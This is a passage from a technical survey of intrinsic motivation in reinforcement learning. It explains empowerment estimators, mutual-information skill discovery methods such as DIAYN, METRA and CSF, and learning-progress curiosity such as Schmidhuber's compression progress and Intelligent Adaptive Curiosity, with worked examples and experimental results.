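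$$\mathfrak{E} \approx \max_{p_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i p_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + g_i\, p_i)$$

where $P$ is the total power and $p_i$ is the share that goes to channel $i$. An algorithm called water-filling finds the best shares by giving power to the strongest channel until the next one offers an equal return, and then dividing any further power between them.

Suppose a push moves a cart twice as far forwards as sideways, so that $g$ is 4 for the forward channel and 1 for the sideways channel. With a total power of 1, the best split is 0.875 forwards and 0.125 sideways, which gives 1.17 bits, compared with 1.08 bits for an even split. If the total power were below 0.75, the best split would put all of it in the forward channel.

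The calculation is quick, but the assumption of proportional effects hides sudden changes, such as the new options an agent gains the moment it touches a box that moves only on contact. The result also depends on the power limit. Salge and colleagues report that some combinations of power limit and step length made a simulated pendulum swing endlessly or rest at the bottom instead of balancing upright.

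*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) used the approximation to show that, with noise and power fixed, empowerment depends only on how sensitive later states are to the agent's actions, which is why unstable positions score highly. With empowerment measured over half a second, a simulated pendulum whose motor was limited to 1 newton-metre reached the upright position after about 13 seconds and stayed there. The same method balanced a double pendulum that had a motor only at its middle joint.

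These controllers used known equations of motion. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) instead learns the matrix from raw states or images, then applies the same capacity formula. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the calculation to a flock of 125 agents by treating the effects of other agents' actions as extra noise.

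### Telling real outcomes from substitutes

Contrastive estimators train a network, called a critic, to give high scores to combinations of state, action and later state that occurred, and low scores to combinations in which the later state has been replaced. They don't assume that the world is linear. In one common version, InfoNCE, the critic picks the real later state from $N$ candidates. If its average loss is $L$ bits, the mutual information is at least $\log_2 N - L$. The estimate therefore cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, which is 9 bits for 512 candidates.

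The choice of substitutes determines what the critic measures. The easiest way to get them is to shuffle the later states within a batch of experience, but most of these will come from different starting states. Belikov shows that the critic then estimates

$$I(S, A;\, S') = I(S; S') + I(A; S' \mid S)$$

Only the second term concerns the agent's control. The first measures how well the starting state alone predicts what comes next.

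In a simple example, an agent starts in a random one of eight sealed rooms, each with a lamp and a broken switch. The agent cannot control anything it senses, so its empowerment is zero. But the starting room identifies the later room, so the shuffled estimate is at least 3 bits. In Belikov's more realistic example, a strategy game, the real outcome shows nearly the same base a few seconds later, while the substitutes show other parts of the map. The critic can distinguish the real outcome from the substitutes without using the action, and after that it has almost nothing left to learn. An agent rewarded with this estimate may settle in a few predictable states.

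An estimator should compare an action's outcome with the outcomes of other actions from the same starting state. An agent with a learned model of its world can simulate those outcomes. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes a method for recorded data, where other actions can no longer be tried. It trains one critic on the state and action and a second on the state alone. Subtracting the second score from the first removes what the state alone predicts. Another network learns to estimate this difference from the current state. Because the actions come from the policy that produced the recordings, the method can miss control that this policy rarely used.

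### Choosing among candidate actions

Even a good estimate takes time to affect behaviour if the agent has to learn a new policy from it. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) avoids this delay by training the policy on the task reward alone and using empowerment only when the agent picks an action. The policy proposes 256 candidate actions, and the agent scores each one and selects from them.

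The score comes from two learned models. One predicts the next state from the current state and the candidate action, and the other predicts it from the current state alone. A candidate scores highly if its predicted result is much more likely under the first model than under the second. This is close to the quantity $d(a)$ in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which measures how much an action's results differ from the average over actions. The score covers only one step and doesn't measure how much control the agent will have afterwards, so it is a looser use of empowerment than moving to the state where empowerment is highest.

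The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. At one extreme the agent picks a candidate at random, which leaves the policy unchanged, and at the other it always picks the highest-scoring candidate. The number of candidates stays at 256, so the computing time doesn't vary with $\alpha$.

Kobayashi first tested this on two simple tasks, with 50 random seeds. Performance generally fell as $\alpha$ increased when the task was to balance a pole that starts upright, which requires little exploration. It rose with $\alpha$ when the task was to move a point from a random position to a goal, which requires more. Kobayashi then tested three simulated walking and running tasks, with eight seeds each. The full method, which drew a new $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 for every episode, came first on Cheetah and second on Walker, where always taking the highest score did best. On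 Quadruped, choosing at random gave the best final result, though the full method improved faster early on. Kobayashi switched off the selection step for the final evaluation, so empowerment affected only the experience the agents gathered.

The mixed rankings are stronger evidence for varying the amount of exploration than for using empowerment to guide it. None of the comparison methods scored candidates by novelty or surprise, which might have worked just as well.

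Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, plan further ahead. Their controller samples whole sequences of actions and predicts the path each would produce. It scores each path with the linear-Gaussian approximation, uses the scores to improve the sequence, carries out the first action and plans again. They tested it on pendulums that start hanging down, with a task reward only when the pole is within 0.1 radians of upright. With that reward alone, the controller failed every time because it never found the upright position. For four standard ways of sampling sequences, the table gives the share of time spent upright after the initial swing-up, with empowerment alone and with the task reward added.

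| Sampling method | Single pendulum | Pole on a cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral control | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

Empowerment brought the simpler machines close enough to the goal for the task reward to take effect. On the double pendulum, empowerment alone achieved almost nothing, and two of the four sampling methods failed even with both rewards. Chung and colleagues also found that the controller needed many simulated paths and was very sensitive to the horizon, and that longer horizons sometimes made it worse.

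## Learning skills by maximising mutual information

On an open grid, the nearly ten million sequences of ten actions end in only 221 different cells. To control where it ends up, an agent therefore needs about one behaviour per outcome, far fewer than one per sequence. A skill is a behaviour of this kind. To use one, the agent picks a label $z$, holds it fixed, and follows a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that takes the label as an extra input.

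### From action sequences to skills

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, carried empowerment over to skills. They put the label where the action sequence had been and measured its mutual information with the state $S_f$ in which the skill ends:

$$I(Z;\, S_f \mid s_0) = H(Z \mid s_0) - H(Z \mid S_f, s_0)$$

The two terms work as they did for actions, so labels that lead to the same place count as one. If one label always leads to the kitchen and two others always lead to the garden, the agent has three labels but only two skills, and the mutual information between labels and places is at most 1 bit.

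The variational bound from the previous section also applies here, with a discriminator network $q(z \mid s_0, s_f)$ that predicts the label instead of the action. When a skill ends, the agent receives the reward $\log q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(z \mid s_0)$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing that label. The agent can also learn $p$ by increasing the probability of labels that earn high rewards. Learning $p$ is the same maximisation over inputs that defines channel capacity.

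In one test, an agent with 30 labels moved around a grid, and one move in five was followed by a random push. The labels stayed equally probable, so the highest possible reward was $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. After training, the agent went to a different small patch of the grid for most labels.

A second grid showed why skills need feedback. It had a narrow corridor leading to an open square, where cells alternated in a checkerboard pattern between allowing only left and right moves and allowing only up and down moves. A wrong move sent the agent to a corner from which it rarely escaped. Moves also failed at random, so an agent that fixed its actions in advance soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Exact open-loop empowerment was low in the square and fell as action sequences grew longer, which would have kept an empowerment-seeking agent out. A skill's policy chooses each action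 based on the current state, and Gregor and colleagues found that their agent learned to reach many parts of the square safely.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) also proposed a version of its method without explicit skill labels, which scaled better. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that the reward in this version is biased when the environment is random, which can lead to worse skills.

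### DIAYN's training loop

The method that most later work builds on is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, tested on simulated robots. Its discriminator looks at every state along the way, so the agent gets a reward at each step instead of one at the end. Training repeats this loop:

1. Draw a label $z$ at random, with all labels equally likely.
2. Act for a whole episode with the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$.
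3. Train the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$ to name the label from each state the agent visited.
4. Give the agent a reward for each of those states:

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

5. Update the policy to collect more of this reward, with a small bonus for acting randomly.

With eight labels, $-\log_2 p(z)$ is always 3 bits. The reward is 3 bits if the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 1, 2 bits if it gives one half, and zero if it gives one eighth, which is chance. A state that looks typical of another skill earns a negative reward. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the labels are easy to tell apart, so training avoids the instability of methods in which two networks compete.

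The bonus for randomness comes from the full objective, which has two more terms besides the mutual information:

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) \;=\; H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The subtracted term on the left discourages skills that differ only in their actions. For example, a robot arm can grip a cup harder or more softly without moving it, and nobody watching the cup could tell the two grips apart. The last term on the right encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

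DIAYN keeps the label probabilities equal throughout training. Eysenbach and colleagues found that when the agent learned these probabilities, as *Variational Intrinsic Control* allows, it drew the skills that were already distinctive more and more often, and the others got no practice. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, only a handful of skills remained in use. This criticism applies to only one version of the earlier method, since *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out that Gregor and colleagues also suggested fixed probabilities and used them in their experiments.

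With no task reward, HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged robot called Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. When the researchers took the skill that scored best on a standard task and trained it further on that task, it improved faster than a policy trained from scratch. Their comparison did not count the training needed to learn the skills.

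### Why eight neighbouring spots are enough

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a large room and has eight skills. In one solution, each skill moves the agent to a different one of the eight surrounding cells and keeps it there. In another, each skill moves the agent in a different direction until it reaches a wall. In both cases, the discriminator can identify the label from the first step onwards, so every step earns 3 bits. This is the maximum for eight skills, because eight equally likely labels contain only 3 bits of information.

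The formula does not refer to distance, so stretching the room to ten times its size or renaming every cell would not change the mutual information. Standing still is also easier to learn than crossing a room, so an agent can reach the maximum and stop exploring.

Acting randomly gives the agent some reason to spread its skills out. Suppose each skill spends 90% of its time in its own cell and 5% in each of the two neighbouring cells of its ring. In the ring next to the start, skills stray into one another's cells, and the average reward falls to 2.43 bits. Two cells out, there is a gap between neighbouring skills, and the average is 2.90 bits. Three cells out, no two skills share a cell, and the reward is back to 3 bits. Once the skills stop overlapping, this part of the reward gives the agent no reason to go on to the walls.

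Eysenbach and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in grid worlds, the full objective with its entropy terms is maximised when the skills divide all the cells evenly. The proof doesn't extend to robots with continuous movement, where the skills often stayed close to their starting point.

### METRA: paying for distance

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) responded by building distance into the objective. They replaced mutual information with a Wasserstein measure, which depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They defined the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. That number is the same whatever the camera shows, whereas comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to how far apart two places are.

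In practice, a network $\phi$ places every state at a point in a small space, often of only two dimensions, and each label $z$ is a direction in that space. The agent's reward is how far it moves in the chosen direction:

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \text{with } \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1 \text{ for every single step}$$

The limit prevents $\phi$ from inflating the rewards by stretching the space, because two states can be at most as far apart in the new space as the number of steps between them. The rewards along a path add up to $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$, which depends only on where the agent started and finished. A skill that steps into a neighbouring cell and stays there can collect at most 1 in the whole episode, while one that walks twenty steps away can collect 20.

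The small space also means that $\phi$ can represent only some of the differences between states. A robot can change the pose of its legs in a few steps, but crossing the floor takes many, so in two dimensions $\phi$ learned to represent the robot's position on the floor.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Ant and HalfCheetah received exact readings of their joints and positions. The other three agents, a four-legged Quadruped, a Humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, received only 64-by-64-pixel images. The moving robots were scored by the number of one-unit squares or intervals of floor that 48 randomly drawn skills reached. The kitchen arm was scored by how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave, its skills completed. METRA had the best coverage in most environments, and it was the only method whose skills moved Quadruped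 and Humanoid around using images alone.

The researchers then froze the skills and trained a second policy to choose among them for a task. Three of the tasks gave a reward of 10 for reaching a randomly placed goal, one gave 2.5 for each of four goals in turn, and one gave 1 for each hurdle that HalfCheetah jumped. METRA came first or close to first on all five. These tasks mostly reward travel, which METRA's objective favours, and the image-based walkers could tell their position from the coloured floors, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks that depend on fine movements.

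Park and colleagues also note that distance in the new space is the same in both directions. Dropping off a ledge may take one step while climbing back takes fifty, but $\phi$ can place the top and bottom at most one unit apart.

### A defence of mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA works for reasons that have little to do with Wasserstein distance. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They first observed that METRA's software limits step length only on average. After long training on Ant, the average squared step was 0.988, but individual steps varied widely.

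They then compared METRA with a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between a label and a pair of successive states. Writing $\Delta$ for $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top} z\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta^{\top} z'}\Big]$$

The first term is high when steps point in the direction of their own label. The second term penalises steps that also match randomly drawn labels. Long steps match some of these labels strongly, so the penalty limits step length. To a second-order approximation, this is the same limit that METRA imposes on average, so training $\phi$ as METRA does is close to maximising mutual information.

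Its reward for the policy differs in using only the first term. Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), that trains $\phi$ with the whole bound and rewards the policy with the first term alone. When they added the second term to the reward, making it ordinary mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills on Ant. Replacing $\Delta^{\top} z$ with other ways of scoring a match was just as damaging.

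The CSF experiments used METRA's five environments and Robobin, where a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects, with ten random seeds each. The table shows which method did better at covering ground or completing tasks, at staying at a given goal without further training, and at tasks where a second policy chose the skills.

| Environment | Coverage | Staying on a goal | Tasks with a second policy |
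|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | About equal | CSF | CSF |
| HalfCheetah | About equal | About equal | About equal |
| Quadruped | METRA | METRA, slightly | METRA |
| Humanoid | About equal | METRA, slightly | About equal |
| Kitchen | About equal | METRA, slightly | Not tested |
| Robobin | CSF, by a wide margin | About equal | Not tested |

CSF matches METRA closely enough to show that a skill learner doesn't need the Wasserstein measure. But the failed test on Ant supports Park and colleagues' original criticism, because mutual information worked well for learning a representation of states but poorly as a reward for the policy. The two successful methods, CSF and METRA, both reward the agent for moving through the representation space.

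### Which tasks the skills can serve

Better training might not be enough if the skills that maximise $I(S;Z)$ are unsuited to later tasks. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out what those skills would be.

A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. If a task's reward depends only on the state, a policy's score is the average reward across states, weighted by these shares. The achievable sets of shares form a solid with flat faces. For any such reward, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward.

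Mutual-information skills always lie at corners, so each of them is the best possible policy for some task. They don't include every corner, however. The optimum uses only the policies whose shares differ most from the average over all skills, and those in use all differ from it by the same amount. (The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm stops at the same condition, when every action in use stands out equally.)

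Suppose a robot can choose among only three policies, or mix them:

| Policy | Kitchen | Study | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Go to the study | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Pace between them | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Mutual information is highest, at 0.8 bits, when the robot uses the first two policies equally. The average is then 40% kitchen, 40% study and 20% corridor. Pacing differs from that average by only 0.15 bits, so it gets a probability of zero. If the later task is to patrol the corridor, pacing is the best policy, but the robot has not learned it as a skill.

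In a world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the optimum contains at most $|S|$ distinct skills, unless extra policies happen to be exactly as far from the average. There can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. With ten states and four actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to about a million potentially optimal policies, and any additional labels duplicate existing skills.

The theorem also contains a favourable result. Suppose the agent must choose a starting distribution over states, $\rho$, before an opponent picks the reward $r$. It can then adapt to a new distribution $\rho^*$, but pays for moving away from $\rho$:

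$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{reward missed}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)}_{\text{cost of adapting}}\Big] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the best distribution for the reward. The best starting point is the average over the mutual-information skills, which the robot can produce by picking a skill at random. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also minimises the distance from their average to the furthest policy.

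This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a finite set of states, skills that can each have their own parameters, and a worst-case reward, although the tasks people set are rarely adversarial. It also assumes that the agent adapts by shifting its distribution over states directly, whereas a real learner can only adjust its policy's parameters and has to explore to find out which states result. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of adaptation idealised. The result about missing skills needs no assumption about adaptation, so it is more secure. Both results apply to plain mutual information, not to the modified rewards of METRA and CSF.

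### Guiding skills with motions and human labels

Distance alone doesn't separate useful movements from useless ones when a body has many joints. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tried DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. METRA's skills moved the arms, legs, torso and head independently and at random, and neither method produced anything close to ordinary human movement.

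Their own method starts from 20 recorded human motions of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. Before the humanoid does anything, a network learns to place all the frames of one motion at the same point on a sphere, away from the points for other motions. DIAYN's reward then measures how closely the humanoid's current state matches the direction of its label. When the label is the point for a recorded motion, maximising the reward means imitating that motion. Labels from elsewhere on the sphere produce variations. The recordings contained only one sidestep, to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts and to punch at targets that weren't in any recording.

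In a later task, the humanoid had to reach goals in a 20-metre-square arena while sidestepping or walking backwards. It kept to the required style even when this meant a long detour. A humanoid trained with CALM, a competing imitation method, ended up running forwards instead.

Rho and colleagues chose DIAYN over METRA because METRA can fail to reward walking. A walking humanoid returns to almost the same pose after each stride. If it senses its pose but not its place in the room, the start and end of a stride are the same state, and METRA's total reward for the stride is zero. DIAYN avoids this problem because it scores each state separately.

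*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) guides a METRA-like agent with a person's judgements instead of recordings. The person marks a few short clips as good, neutral or bad, and the agent asks about the kinds of state that the person has marked least. Every other state then gets a weight $w(s)$ between 0 and 2, based on its distances in METRA's space from the nearest good, neutral and bad states. For example, a state 0.5 from a good one, 1 from a neutral one and 3 from a bad one gets a weight of 1.54. With the good and bad distances swapped, the weight is 0.46. *COLLIE* multiplies METRA's reward by $w(s)$, so travel through the first state earns over three times as much reward as the same travel through the second.

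Luan and colleagues report that the agents avoided hazards and that their performance on later tasks approached their performance with perfect guidance. The method assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally desirable, which is doubtful at the edge of a drop, where one step separates a good state from a very bad one. Since the weight is never negative, travel in a bad region earns less reward but no penalty.

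### Getting more from stored experience

Skill learners usually store their experience and train on it repeatedly, but the meaning of a skill label changes during training. Label 5 may send a robot north early on and east later, while the stored paths to the north still carry label 5. Training on both gives the learner conflicting examples of the same skill, and reusing the data more often makes this worse.

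Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* by relabelling stored paths. When training $\phi$, they replace each path's original label with the path's direction on the current map, $\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$, scaled to length 1. With these labels, the map could satisfy its objective by making all paths point the same way, so they add a term that spreads the directions out. The policy trains on a mixture of original and new labels.

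They also found that METRA's skills depended on where the robot was. Robots always trained from the same starting point followed quite different paths under the same label when they started elsewhere. To fix this, they give the policy a compressed observation that omits what $\phi$ already records, which is mostly position. With both changes, the method had better coverage than METRA, CSF, DIAYN and a fourth method in every environment they tried, over four seeds. These environments included a simulated dog and fish for which the other methods found no meaningful skills.

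### Varied answers from language models

The same objective can make a language model's answers more varied. This helps when a model can try a problem several times and only one answer has to be correct, as in programming with automatic tests. Researchers measure success in this setting with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Training a model to be right on its first attempt tends to make all its attempts alike, so the extra ones add little.

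Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, add a label to the prompt, such as "Strategy 3", and train the model so that different labels produce different answers. For an answer to question $x$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ (words or pieces of words), the extra reward is

$$r = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}$$

A token earns a high reward if it is much more likely under the model's current label than on average over all $N$ labels. The model can compute these probabilities itself, so no discriminator is needed. With five labels, one token can earn up to 2.32 bits, which is the most information a whole answer can carry about its label. The summed rewards for a long answer can therefore exceed the true mutual information.

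The first test used a small model that received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. When trained only to be correct, the model learned one way of answering and solved 79.3% of problems with either one attempt or five. With the extra reward, it tended to use different operations for different labels. It then solved 89.7% of problems with five attempts, but only 39.0% with one.

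On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the extra reward raised pass@$k$ by about 3% on average for two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, without lowering their accuracy on a single attempt. Training on the mutual-information reward alone, with no information about which answers were correct, improved pass@$k$ by 5.2% for Qwen and 0.8% for Llama. These figures leave out runs in which training broke down. For a smaller model already heavily trained in mathematics, pass@$k$ rose by 5.2% with the correctness reward alone but fell by 9.8% with both rewards. The gains also didn't carry over to programming problems, where Llama fell well below its original score.

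Shah and colleagues prove that more mutual information guarantees a larger improvement in pass@$k$, but only if answers that differ more between labels also differ more in their chance of being correct. A model could break that condition by starting each answer with a different phrase and then solving every problem in the same way. Its answers would be easy to tell apart but no more useful than a single answer.

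## Learning progress: rewarding a falling prediction error

With learning progress as its objective, an agent keeps a model that predicts what will happen next, and its reward is the amount by which the model has recently improved. A situation that the model already predicts well gives no reward, and neither does one that it can never predict, because the prediction error doesn't fall in either case. By contrast, an agent can collect a large reward for empowerment, or for skills that are easy to tell apart, long after it has stopped learning about its world.

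### Schmidhuber's proposal

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent with two recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. One network predicted the agent's next inputs. The other chose the actions, and its reward was proportional to the first network's errors. He explains in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* that this design optimistically assumed the predictor would improve wherever its errors were large. The agent was therefore vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

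His 1991 design rewarded the agent when the predictor improved, and he tried two ways of estimating that improvement. In one, a "confidence network" learned how reliable the predictions were, and the agent's reward was the change in reliability. In the other, a network learned to forecast how much training would change the predictor's output, and the reward was the absolute value of that forecast. Noise keeps changing the predictor's targets, but over time it hardly changes the predictor, and the forecasting network can learn this. A 1995 version based the reward on how far each observation shifted the predictor's probabilities, which is a form of information gain.

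A reward for improvement can lead an agent to new places to learn, even though it has made no progress there yet, if the agent can generalize from earlier experience. Schmidhuber gives the example of a room full of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few of each, the agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

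### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. A model that predicts data well also shortens it, because one can store the model and a list of its mistakes instead of the data. Let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits needed to store the model $p$ and everything it gets wrong about the history $h$. The reward for moving from the old model $p_t$ to the new one $p_{t+1}$ is the number of bits saved:

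$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t,\, h_{\le t+1}) - C(p_{t+1},\, h_{\le t+1})$$

Both models have to describe the same history, including the newest observation. Otherwise the reward would depend on whether the latest data happened to be easy to describe.

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 digits that look random. Storing them takes about 3,322 bits. The agent then notices that they repeat a block of ten. The block takes 33 bits, and if the rule for repeating it takes another 50, the total falls to 83 bits and the agent receives a reward of about 3,240, the number of bits saved. If the digits were random, no model could shorten them and the reward would be zero. The total has to include the size of the model, because otherwise the agent would be rewarded for memorising all 1,000 digits, which saves no bits.

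An agent can get this reward without acting, by finding a pattern in data it already has. How much reward it gets depends on what kinds of pattern it can find. For example, a very short program can generate the digits of $\pi$, but a learner that only counts how often digits follow one another will never compress them.

Testing both models on the whole history takes longer as the history grows, so Schmidhuber's programs measured only the recent effects of learning. He argues that compression progress also explains science, art, music and jokes, but his early experiments tested a much smaller claim. They showed that intrinsic rewards of this kind could make agents explore better than random action and learn tasks faster.

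### Why progress must be compared within one kind of situation

A simple way to measure progress is to compare the agent's average error now with what it was a little earlier. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* describes how this goes wrong. A robot that keeps bumping into a wall makes large prediction errors. If it then stops and looks at the wall, nothing changes, so its errors become small. Its average error has fallen, so it receives a reward for progress. It can earn the same reward again by repeating the cycle, without learning anything.

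*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a robot in front of a television showing static. If the robot's prediction error averages 0.9 with its eyes open and 0.1 with them closed, closing them counts as an improvement of 0.8, which may be far more than it could gain by learning.

The solution is to compare each situation with earlier situations of the same kind. When the robot closes its eyes, it should compare its error with the error from the last time its eyes were closed. That error was also 0.1, so there is no progress. But nobody has told the robot which situations are of the same kind, so it has to form the categories itself from the stream of sensor and motor values.

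### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, step by step

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) forms these categories by dividing the robot's experience into regions. In the version that Oudeyer and colleagues published in 2007, the robot does the following:

1. It stores each experience as a list of numbers covering what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
2. At first, one region covers everything. When a region contains too many experiences (250 in the earliest version), the robot cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
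3. Each region has its own predictor. In the experiments this simply found the most similar stored experience and predicted the same outcome.
4. After every action, the robot adds the squared prediction error to the list for the region the action belonged to. When a region splits, both halves inherit its list.
5. The robot smooths each list and calculates how fast the error is falling.
6. To choose its next action, the robot samples some possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region shows the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead, so that it keeps collecting data from neglected regions.

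For step 5, let $e(k)$ be the error at the $k$th visit to a region. The smoothed error is the average over the latest visit and the $\theta$ visits before it, and learning progress is the drop in that average over $\tau$ visits:

$$\bar e(k) = \frac{1}{\theta + 1}\sum_{i=0}^{\theta} e(k - i), \qquad L(k) = \bar e(k - \tau) - \bar e(k)$$

The typical settings are $\theta = 25$ and $\tau = 15$, so the robot compares the average of its last 26 errors in a region with the same average 15 visits earlier, counting only visits to that region.

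Suppose the error in a region stays at 0.80 for 50 visits, falls by 0.02 at each of the next 30 visits, and then stays at 0.20:

| Visit | Latest error | Average of last 26 errors | Same average 15 visits earlier | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 95 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 110 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
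| 125 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The reward is zero on both plateaus, although the error on the first is four times as high. The reward also lags behind the learning. At visit 95, the robot has learned nothing for 15 visits but still measures almost as much progress as at visit 80. Less smoothing would shorten the delay, but a few lucky predictions in a noisy region could then be mistaken for learning.

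Step 6 uses the latest progress in a region as the forecast for the next visit, and it plans only one action ahead. A robot using it would not cross a corridor that offers little learning progress to reach a room that offers more. Oudeyer and colleagues accepted this limit to keep their results easy to interpret, but they note that any standard reinforcement learning method could maximise the same reward over a longer period.

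### A toy that responds to sound

The first test took place in a simulated room containing a toy and a robot with two wheels. At each step the robot set the speed of each wheel and made a sound with a pitch between 0 and 1, then tried to predict its next distance from the toy. The pitch determined how the toy behaved:

| Pitch | What the toy does | How hard the distance is to predict |
|---|---|---|
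| 0 to 0.33 | Moves at random | Impossible |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | Stays still | Learnable, but depends on both wheel speeds |
| 0.67 to 1 | Jumps to the robot | Easy, because it is always about zero |

The robot had no information about these zones or about which of its three settings controlled the sound. It acted at random for the first 250 steps, until its first region was full. It then made mostly high sounds, where its errors fell quickly. Once it could predict those almost perfectly, it switched to the middle zone and began to vary its wheel speeds. It rarely made low sounds after the start.

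Oudeyer and colleagues then measured how quickly the robot learned to predict the toy in the middle zone. At first a robot acting at random was ahead, because a third of its sounds fell in that zone while the IAC robot was concentrating on the easy zone. In a typical run, the IAC robot switched to the middle zone after about 3,000 actions and soon overtook the random robot. Over 100 repetitions, the IAC robot's error stopped falling after 4,583 actions on average, compared with 11,980 for the random robot, so it learned about 2.6 times faster. Its final error was also slightly lower. The IAC robot also learned faster than one that always chose the action with the largest expected error.

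More frequent practice in the middle zone probably explains only part of the gain. A robot taking 11,980 random actions makes about 4,000 sounds in that zone. The IAC robot took only 4,583 actions in total, most of them outside the zone, so it seems to have chosen more useful wheel speeds as well. However, the test covered only the zone where the researchers knew there was something worth learning, which favours any method that ends up there.

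The 2007 paper is inconsistent about how often the robot acted at random. The method description gives a typical rate of 0.35, but the results give 0.15 to explain why the robot spent 85% of its time in the middle zone rather than all of it. Neither rate quite fits, because a third of random sounds also fall in the middle zone. A rate of 0.15 would put the robot there 90% of the time and a rate of 0.35 about 77%, while 85% implies a rate of about 0.22. Oudeyer and Kaplan used 0.1 in their earlier report on the same room. The order of the stages doesn't depend on the exact rate, but anyone repeating the experiment has to guess it.

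### A robot dog on a play mat

The second experiment used a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bite by crouching in the direction it was facing, and swing a leg. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the head, one for the depth of the crouch, and two for the strength and angle of the swing. Three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the dog's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

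Acting at random almost never produces a bite or a swinging toy, because the dog has to face the right way at the same moment. With IAC, the dog's behaviour in one run went through these stages:

1. It tried everything equally often.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and just looked around.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions.
5. It looked at the area around one toy, learning how the toy came in and out of view.
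6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, often successfully.
7. It bashed the toy that could be bashed.

In the 2004 report on this setup, the dog sometimes aimed its actions at the right toy 30 times as often as it would have by acting randomly. Nobody had programmed it to bite or bash the toys, and its reward depended only on its predictions.

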